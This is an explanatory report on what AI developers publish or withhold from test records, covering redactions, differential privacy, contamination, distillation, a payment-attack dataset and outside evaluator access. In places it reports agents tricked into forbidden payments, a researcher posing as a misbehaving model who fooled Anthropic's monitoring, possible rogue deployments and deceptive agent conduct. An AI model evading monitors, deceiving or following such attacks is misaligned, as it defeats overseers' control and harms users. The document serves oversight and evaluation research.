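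OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, showed how privacy measures can make data useless. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work with fewer redactions. The second version arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), it still hid many of their own names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches.

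In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for, among other things, deleting billions of conversations. They also said it had replaced about a tenth of the 20 million they had selected. It had deleted about half of the replaced conversations and blamed a processing error for most of the rest. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the accusations and said it had spent millions of dollars on producing evidence. Whoever is right, deleting conversations promptly protects users but leaves outsiders less to check.

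By October OpenAI was using the sample in its own defence. Its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. But both sides can argue about a rate because they know how many conversations were searched, and no incident report provides that kind of total. Both have asked Stein to rule without a trial, and in November he had not yet decided whether training on the articles was lawful, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

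### Adding noise to a count

A developer could instead keep the conversations private and publish only statistics about them, but statistics can also expose people. If a developer reports one suicide attempt in Iceland in March, and a newspaper there covered a suicide attempt that month, readers may connect the two.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006, limits this risk by adding random noise to a statistic before publication. The noise has to make the published result about equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Formally, a method M satisfies differential privacy if

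Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and every set S of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is close to zero, e^ε is close to 1, so the two probabilities are nearly equal and the result reveals almost nothing about any individual.

For a count of people, a common method is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, with scale 1/ε. The average size of the error is then also 1/ε. Suppose that four users came to serious harm in a month and the developer publishes that count with noise:

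| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the published count is within 2 of the true count | 18% | 86% | Over 99% |
| Chance that the published count is zero or negative | 34% | 1% | Almost none |
| Most certain that a reader with a 50% suspicion about one person could become | 52% | 73% | 95% |

At ε = 0.1 the developer might publish a count of 15 or −7, so a reader couldn't tell four injured people from none. At ε = 1 the count is usable, but someone who already suspected that a neighbour was among the four could become considerably more confident of it.

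The same noise would hardly affect a large count. An average error of 10 would be only 0.25% of a true count of 4,000. Developers can therefore protect privacy strongly when they publish how often common problems occur. Rare and serious events, which matter most for safety, are the hardest to publish this way.

The difficulty is greatest with a single death. Readers want to know whether the number is zero or one, and differential privacy is designed to hide that difference. For readers to be right at least 95% of the time in either case, the published result must indicate a death with a probability of at least 0.95 if there was one and at most 0.05 if there was none. The ratio of these probabilities is at least 19, so e^ε must be at least 19 and ε at least about 2.9. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so it applies to any choice of noise.

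So much caution is probably unnecessary for a single worldwide total. Nobody could identify four people among a billion users from the count alone, so a developer could reasonably publish it exactly. But researchers who want to know the cause need the count broken down by country, month, model version and type of harm, and small counts in narrow categories can identify people. Adding noise of scale 1 to every category would make a table of zeros and ones almost meaningless.

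The developer also has to decide whether to count conversations or users. If one user might account for thirty dangerous conversations, a count of conversations needs thirty times as much noise as a count of users. The noise doesn't correct errors in the original count, so a developer that missed half the incidents could protect users' privacy well and still publish the wrong number.

### Scores, summaries, consent and invented records

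Another option is to publish the scores and withhold the text. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on scientific work. They ran 178 requests from users of their company's product on each of nine models and had three AI judges score the results. They plan to release de-identified scores and the analysis code, but not the requests, attached files or transcripts, which they describe as user content.

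Outsiders will be able to use the scores to redo the averages, compare models request by request and look for biased judges. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also among the models tested, and it favoured its own work by 0.83 points on a ten-point scale after adjustment for its general strictness. But the judges marked 31.4% of assessments for overclaiming, and without the text nobody outside the company can check whether the agents did overclaim. Outsiders with only the scores from a safety test would not discover that the grader had marked the chemistry student's toxic gas recipe as a refusal.

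The K-Bench users' text was withheld from release, but Brueckner and colleagues sent the users' requests and files to nine outside AI providers without removing personal details. The providers had agreed not to keep the material. The company's terms of service allowed it to analyse users' content, but it did not ask these users individually for permission.

Machine-written summaries show more about what happened than scores do. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, groups the summaries by topic and discards groups that are too small. Publishing these summaries can show what people commonly use a model for and which kinds of misuse are growing. They are much less useful for studying rare incidents, because discarding small groups to protect the four injured users also removes their cases from the results.

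A developer could publish summaries of individual incidents instead, but an AI model writing them may include details that help identify someone. When Wen and Li instructed their agents not to identify anyone, 58% of the answers that gave no name still described the person in some detail. One answer withheld the name of a research fellow in biochemical engineering but gave two institutions and an unusual job title. Readers also have to trust that the summary is fair. METR's AI reader, for instance, failed to make clear that one agent's conduct in the Hugging Face attack was deceptive.

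If users consented, developers could publish the full text of their conversations, which outsiders could reread and rescore. But consent works only if people understand what they are agreeing to. When Li told Anthropic about the scientists who had been identified, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Many could reasonably have taken this to mean they would stay anonymous. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users similarly allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

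Even well-informed users can't consent on behalf of the colleagues, children and patients they mention. Relying on consent also produces an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users received dangerous advice about self-harm, a rate of 0.1%. If 10% of the other users agree to publication but only 1% of those 1,000 do, the published data will include 10 such users among about 99,900, and the rate will appear to be about 0.01%, a tenth of the true figure. People who misuse a model to commit crimes will hardly ever volunteer. Donated conversations can therefore show that a failure happened and how it unfolded, but not how common it is.

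Synthetic records, which a person or a model invents to resemble real ones, don't require consent if they don't describe anyone real. Researchers could use an invented conversation about suicide to test whether a new model repeats an old model's mistake. But a synthetic record that stays close to a real case can expose the person behind it. Human judges could not reliably tell Wen and Li's invented interviews from real ones. The researchers did not publish the interviews because agents could identify many of the people they were based on. If a developer changes enough details to prevent this, the record is no longer evidence of what its model did to anyone. Somebody outside the company has to read the real conversation, perhaps in a secure room, to find out whether the company has described a real death accurately.

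## Security limits: dangerous content, spoiled tests and copied models

Publishing test records can do harm even when they contain nothing about real people. An attacker could learn from a model's answers about poisons or computer break-ins. The questions could end up in future models' training data, which would spoil the test. A rival company could train its own model on the published reasoning. These harms come from different parts of the record, so a developer can usually prevent one without withholding everything.

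### Scores, topics, questions and answers

In the invented refusal test, the only dangerous part of the reply to the chemistry student is the recipe for toxic gas. If the developer replaced the recipe with the words "two products and directions", an attacker would learn nothing, and a reader could still see that the grader wrongly counted the reply as a refusal. The reader could no longer tell whether the directions would work, but a chemist with access to the original could.

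| What the developer publishes | What an attacker might gain | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A reason to try the model | How the model compares with others and with human experts |
| List of topics | A rough idea of which subjects matter | Whether the test covers the danger in the company's claim |
| Question | Sometimes a hint about which problem to solve | Whether the question is clear and hard enough |
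| Full answer | Possibly the solution | Whether the grader scored it correctly |

Specialists call the risk in the first row an attention hazard, because news of a dangerous ability may give somebody the idea of using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models could help people with limited training in biology match or beat experts. The paper acknowledges the hazard but argues that concealing the result would hold back the development of safeguards. This is a good argument for publishing a score, but not for publishing the answers.

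The industry's own guidelines set similar limits. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed three levels of disclosure for biology tests in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main results and one example question with any hazardous details blacked out. Trusted experts would also see detailed descriptions of possible attacks. Only those who need them, such as the developer and some government agencies, would get private datasets and details of a model's specific weaknesses. Information about the weaknesses could be shared more widely once they were fixed, or after a set period such as 12 months.

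There is little public evidence on how much a published test answer would help an attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study AI assistance with weapons risk breaking national security laws or treaties. They often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and governments classify much of the relevant data. The novice study measured what people could do with a model, so it doesn't show what they could do with a file of test records.

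Users can already question a released model, so publishing answers would reveal most where that model refuses. The answers that most need protection are therefore correct ones from versions without safeguards. Other records are much safer to publish. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, divides biology tests into public ones, private ones on knowledge with both good and harmful uses, and private ones that bear directly on harmful biological agents. Because the questions in a public test are already available, a record from a public multiple-choice test may add only the letter the model chose.

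### A weakness announced and a method withheld

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, the methods or the exact dates, and the companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography. The weaknesses don't affect these newer methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

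The companies thus published something like a score and withheld even the topic. People can't check the warning, but they can act on it, because the advice is to adopt the new standards whichever algorithm is weak. Two days earlier, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in use. He declined to name them, and his agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels. This supports the claim that the weaknesses are real, but to judge whether they are an immediate threat, the public has to trust people who have seen the work.

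Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in real use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), pointed out that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because the discoverer can release the code for anyone to run. But when the target is in use, releasing that code also gives attackers what they need.

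Google tried to avoid this problem in March 2026. Its researchers had found how a future quantum computer could use fewer resources to break the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm a claim without learning the method behind it.

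The proof had two problems. The security firm Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's code to "prove" a better result that it did not have (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the code, and its scientific claim still held. Then a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, worked out a similar method from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney says in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that this took almost exactly two months. Bischoff says in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secret lasted only a few days, but Gidney found the original method and gives a more detailed account.

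Gidney thinks the secrecy was a mistake and says, "We should just publish openly." He argues that announcing a secret method draws people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement may have the same effect. But his experience doesn't show that withholding is always pointless. Two months is long enough to repair many faults in one company's software, though far too short to replace encryption across the internet. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 for their own systems. Withholding a method gives people time to make repairs, so a rule on AI test records should set a date, or an event such as a repair, after which the developer has to publish or justify a further delay.

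Zero-knowledge proofs are unlikely to help with most AI safety claims. They suit exact claims that a computer can verify, such as that a circuit of a certain size gives the right answers. Safety claims often depend on judgment, such as whether a model's reply to a chemistry student was dangerous.

### Questions that models have already seen

Developers train models on text from across the web, so a published question and its answer can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out.

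The direction of the error depends on the test. A model that has memorised answers to a test of dangerous knowledge will probably look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. But a model that has trained on the 500 requests in a refusal test can look safer than it is, because it might refuse all of them and still comply with a harmful request outside the test.

Rewording the questions does not remove the problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) trained models on reworded test questions. Their scores rose even on questions from the same test that had no reworded version in the training data, but not on related tests, so the models had not improved at the broader skill.

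A developer can check its own training data for contamination. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a search for documents that share five-word sequences with test questions, giving more weight to rare sequences. A second search looks for examples with a similar meaning but different words. The developer counts an example only if it also tests the same thing as the question.

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to question the model to find out whether it has seen a test. They can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. If the question is about the capital of France, a model can work out the right answer, but not that the hidden option was "Lyon". A model that often fills such gaps correctly has probably seen the test. Another method is to put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into the published file. If a model later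 produces the sequence, its developer probably trained it on the file or a copy.

None of these methods is fully reliable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method that worked consistently across types of contamination, kinds of access to the model and stages of training.

Recent estimates of the damage differ:

- *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked at 20 tests and found that some base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, could reproduce whole questions and answers. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.
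- *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that contamination raised the scores of widely used models but seldom changed their order. Its method can't detect contamination that affects every model equally.
- *GIM* (2026) compared results on public and private questions for 47 model configurations. The correlation was about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public questions.
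- *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) asked models to forecast events. The gap in performance between models run in the cloud and models run locally was 35.8%, but it shrank to 8.9% on events after the models' training had ended.

In the last result, the models had probably learned the outcomes from ordinary text rather than leaked tests, so it shows how much prior exposure can distort a score, not how often questions leak. GIM is a new test, and its public questions had probably had little time to spread. The first two studies conflict on rankings, perhaps because they examined different models. But a safety claim usually depends on the score itself, for example on whether it is above a danger threshold, so contamination still matters even if it mostly inflates all models' scores together.

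### Hidden, delayed and replacement questions

Evaluators can publish some test requests and keep others hidden. If a model refuses 98% of the public requests but only 90% of equally difficult hidden ones, contamination is a likely explanation. But the hidden set has to be fairly large. A model with a true refusal rate of 98% would fail to refuse at least one of 10 hidden requests nearly one time in five, but it would fail to refuse 10 or more of 100 only about one time in 30,000.

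Hidden test questions protect future tests, but readers can't check them for mistakes. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's service also has to show the developer the questions, so the evaluator needs the developer to promise not to keep them.

Developers can also delay publishing test questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used questions about companies' annual reports that their creator had kept off the public web until the formal release. The delay keeps the test valid only for models trained before the release, but that is enough to check a claim about one model, because a model can't train on questions that appear after its training has ended. A developer can run a test, release the model and then publish the questions. Writing new questions for the next model costs money, but that is a weak reason to keep the old ones secret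 forever.

Replacing questions can take little work if a machine writes the new ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generated new problems and gave three leading models the hidden-option test. The models guessed far fewer of the hidden options than on existing tests. But a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so scores may change even if the models haven't.

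In the meantime, a developer can publish a row for every question, with a number in place of the text. The paired comparison of two biology scores, for example, needed only a record of which answers were right. Outsiders need the text to find a badly worded question or a misgraded refusal, and the developer could publish it after retiring the test.

### Training on someone else's reasoning

A company can improve a weaker model cheaply by training it to imitate a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows the steps as well as the answer. Developers say rivals distill their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Outsiders can't easily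 verify the accusation because Anthropic holds the account records. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a brief from the same month on "adversarial distillation".

There is good public evidence that the technique works, sometimes with very little data. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, which roughly doubled the open model's score on a mathematics competition. By that standard, the about 1,300 transcripts that METR studied after the Hugging Face attack would be enough to worry about.

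However, Muennighoff and colleagues chose their examples for quality and difficulty. Most safety transcripts would be poor training data for a rival. Training on thousands of refusals would mainly produce a model that refuses, and training on failed attempts would produce one that repeats their mistakes. The records valuable to a rival are long, successful chains of thought on hard tasks. If the tasks involve hacking or biology, the developer may have to withhold many of these anyway because the content is dangerous. For the rest, it could publish the answers, tool actions and scores, with short excerpts of reasoning where a finding depends on them.

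This compromise fails when outsiders need to see a lot of the model's reasoning. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 transcripts, three times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used for training. If the behaviour shows only in the chain of thought, a release large enough for the check is also large enough to be useful to a rival.

Copying is partly a safety problem, because the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also takes sales from the original developer, so a company would have reason to object even if copying were safe. One way to separate safety concerns from commercial ones is to propose access that allows checking but prevents copying, such as letting outsiders read the model's reasoning on the company's premises without taking it away. A company that refuses this too probably has another reason, such as protecting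 trade secrets.

### What APort Vault kept back

A dataset released in September 2026 shows how these reasons apply in practice. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested whether people could trick AI agents into making forbidden payments. The attacks came from a public contest, with $6,500 in prizes, to get money out of a simulated bank. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks against 14 models, with and without a program that checks each payment against a written policy.

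At the three levels where the policy allowed only some recipients, the agents made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 runs without the program and in none of 69,297 with it. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the program, so readers have good reason to want the data.

| Part of the record | Published? | Reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| A row for each of 225,964 runs, with the payments and the outcome | Yes | |
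| The attacks, payment policies, scoring code and test plan | Yes | |
| The software that ran the contest, the AI judges' instructions and the security keys | No | A working attack kit is riskier than the attacks alone |
| Transcripts from one model, GLM-5.3 | No | The terms of its developer, Z.ai |
| Seven contest entries | No | Personal information |
| Each AI judge's original verdict, and the codes that explain refused payments | No | None given |

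The published files also contain a canary string, so that people can tell if a model has trained on them.

A reader can still check the main result because the score depends on where the money went, which is in the rows, and not on an AI judge's opinion. The missing GLM-5.3 transcripts lower the count of successful payments at these levels by 34 but do not change the count of forbidden ones. The rows also show that the 140 payments came from only 24 of 790 contest sessions, and that a single session produced 67 of them.

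Other claims are harder to check. Uchibeke writes in one place that readers can recompute how often the two AI judges agreed, and in another that this requires private data. The second statement seems right, because the judges' original verdicts are missing. Readers also can't directly confirm that 148 of the 187 refused payments at these levels were for a forbidden recipient without the refusal codes.

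A more important gap is that the tests used a local copy of the program, not the company's hosted service. The two gave the same decision in a sample of 100 cases, but readers can't repeat that comparison without the company's systems. The copy was also stricter than the published policy at one level. Readers can therefore confirm that the copy stopped every forbidden payment, but not that the hosted service would have.

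Readers lose little when the contest software and keys are withheld for security. The need to keep the judges' instructions secret is less clear, since the judges only reviewed the transcripts and had no control over payments. The published test plan is useful because readers can compare it with what was done. It called for people to check about 300 of the runs, and Uchibeke admits that this did not happen.

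### Deciding what is too dangerous to publish

Canada's federal industry department, ISED, which includes the country's AI Safety Institute, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default. It advises withholding three kinds of material: datasets with dangerous content, methods of getting past a model's safeguards, and test questions that future models might train on. It recommends holding back a large share of the questions, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

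ISED also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive details, and the model's developer may need everything to fix a fault. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. The list of things to withhold doesn't include any commercial secrets or reasoning that a rival might copy.

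Companies have withheld much more than this advice justifies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None included an example question from a chemistry or biology test, although all three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which had recommended publishing a redacted one weeks or months earlier. Readers of Anthropic's report couldn't tell whether its private test of 33 bioweapons questions required the model to recall facts or plan a procedure.

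Some of the missing information could not have helped an attacker, so its omission is hard to defend on security grounds. No report specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion about danger. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI's version asked the model to pick one correct answer. When the test's creators required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI mentioned the format but did not explain how it might affect the result. Newer reports may be better.

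Secrecy is also easier to justify when a company finds that its model can help make a weapon, because the details are dangerous, than when it claims that the model can't. In the second case, the model's failed answers should mostly be harmless, although the questions and the answer key may not be. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some experts want more openness about claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Those claims most need checking because they reassure the public.

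A developer should not decide alone what to withhold, because it benefits when bad results stay secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting developers leave sensitive details out of a report if they show them to an independent third party and publish its statement. Readers then at least know that somebody else has seen the evidence. This would work better if the third party could also object publicly to unnecessary cuts.

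Governments have the necessary secrecy and expertise, but they also have their own interests. When journalists asked why the details of the cryptographic discovery were not public, the British official referred them to the US National Security Agency. That agency protects American communications but also breaks other people's codes, so it may sometimes want a weakness kept secret for longer than the public would.

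Independent specialists could help decide what a developer may withhold. In November, several prominent cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose a broken system (Wheatley, 2026, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*). The group is independent of Anthropic, but it only advises. A similar panel for AI test records would need the right to see the full records and overrule the developer. The developer would have to name the harm it feared from releasing each part it wanted to withhold, and the panel could then ask whether removing a few words or delaying release by six months would be enough.

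## Access for selected outsiders instead of publication

Many records that would be harmful to publish are reasonably safe to show to a few people who have promised to keep them secret. AI companies prefer this approach, and in 2026 several let outside evaluators see internal models, chains of thought and training records. The evaluators learned far more than any law makes companies publish. But the companies could usually choose the evaluators, decide what they saw and cut parts of what they wrote.

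### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the widest assessment of this kind. It examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chains of thought, and described how its staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

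METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it very hard to shut down. Some of the evidence came from an experiment that published records could not replace. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they have to plan in their chain of thought, which monitors can read.

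The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed a number of interesting supporting details without saying so.

A company could also leave the project silently at any time before it approved its disclosures. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. The company with the worst results would have the strongest reason to leave, so a silent exit can make the industry look safer than it is.

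METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A commenter on METR's summary said that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped run the project, described its frustrations in July in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra explains that every question to the companies needed an obvious connection to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training in detail, although the answer might have revealed a danger nobody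 had thought of.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. Then, for months, only a small group at METR could see all the information. When METR could discuss it with more people, those people raised many new considerations. Limiting the number of readers protects secrets, but it makes it less likely that somebody will notice a mistake.

### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

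An embedded evaluator can follow up a surprising answer the same afternoon. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic chose METR and can require narrow redactions to its reports, but can't veto them. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access.

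METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving suggests that such access can produce findings nobody could have worked out from system cards, although most of the work took place before the October announcement. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

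However, the estimate depends heavily on METR's choices. METR's central estimate was that the pace had roughly doubled, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders with the underlying data could try each choice and argue about which was best. Because of Anthropic's redactions, they mainly have to rely on METR's judgment.

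OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced vary a good deal:

| Assessor | What it studies | What it can see | What readers should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some staff | Two reports, after redaction |
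| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its monitors missed | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

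Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The list is a useful safeguard that readers of the Frontier Risk Report did not have.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack and was one of three safety employees it had recently fired. He said the company was quietly retreating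 from the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Internal messages matter because staff use them to discuss problems that they leave out of formal reports. The missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, for instance, would be hard to find in test transcripts. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics about the promise, but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. According to a press report he cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

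Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks from early December, so neither is due to finish before 2027. Apollo has already complained that OpenAI narrowed its project.

Like the open letter that Geoffrey Hinton backed, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* set out conditions for such work in September. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A six-week pilot falls short on the first two conditions, but Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

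### Researchers approved by a regulator

Under EU law, a regulator can choose the outsiders instead of the company. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply through a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many large platforms have their European headquarters there. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. Their project must help people understand a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to elections or to children's health.

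Once the regulator approves a request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't hold the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator then decides. An equivalent rule for AI would have prevented OpenAI from setting the dates of the Hugging Face investigation alone.

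The rules for access to non-public data took effect only on 29 October 2025. The article's first visible results came from an easier duty, letting researchers collect data already public on a platform. That October, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made even this too difficult. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Companies evidently resist even modest requests, but under these rules an authority could punish them, whereas researchers could only complain when Facebook voluntarily gave them faulty data.

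Article 40 was written for platforms, not for the test records of AI models. Applicants have to specify the data they want, which is difficult if they don't know what the company has, so the rules make platforms publish an overview of the data they hold. Applicants seeking data from AI companies would face the same difficulty. An AI company could list its evaluations, incident logs and monitoring records in the same way without revealing their contents.

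### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

An evaluator with secret test questions normally has to reveal them to the developer to run the test. If the evaluator needs a copy of the model instead, the developer has to share it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses "cryptographically secure environments" to test proprietary models.

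A common way to build such an environment uses a processor with a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read. The test would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may output.
2. The processor loads the program into the sealed area and produces a signed code that identifies exactly which program is running. Both sides check the code.
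3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, scores the answers, releases the agreed results and erases the rest.

The program can also compute a code from the model's weights that identifies the version it tested. Both sides still have to trust the maker of the processor, and attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from sealed areas.

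A more basic problem is that nobody reads the answers. If the grader from the invented refusal test ran inside the sealed area, the evaluator would receive only the 98% refusal rate and could not find the misgraded answers. The two sides could agree in advance to show a trusted reader a random 60 of the 490 answers graded as refusals. If 25 of the 490 were actually failures, the reader would have a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one.

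The method therefore works well for a fixed test with a reliable score. It would be of little use in an investigation like the one METR did into the Hugging Face attack, where the investigators kept changing their questions as they learned more.

### How much evidence should reach the public

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" or "auditing" AI safety, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks much more concrete evidence is needed first, and wants outside investigators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind each conclusion. Readers would have to trust that the investigators aren't lying, but could make the difficult scientific judgments for themselves.

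She expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could take part in setting standards. And people could tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

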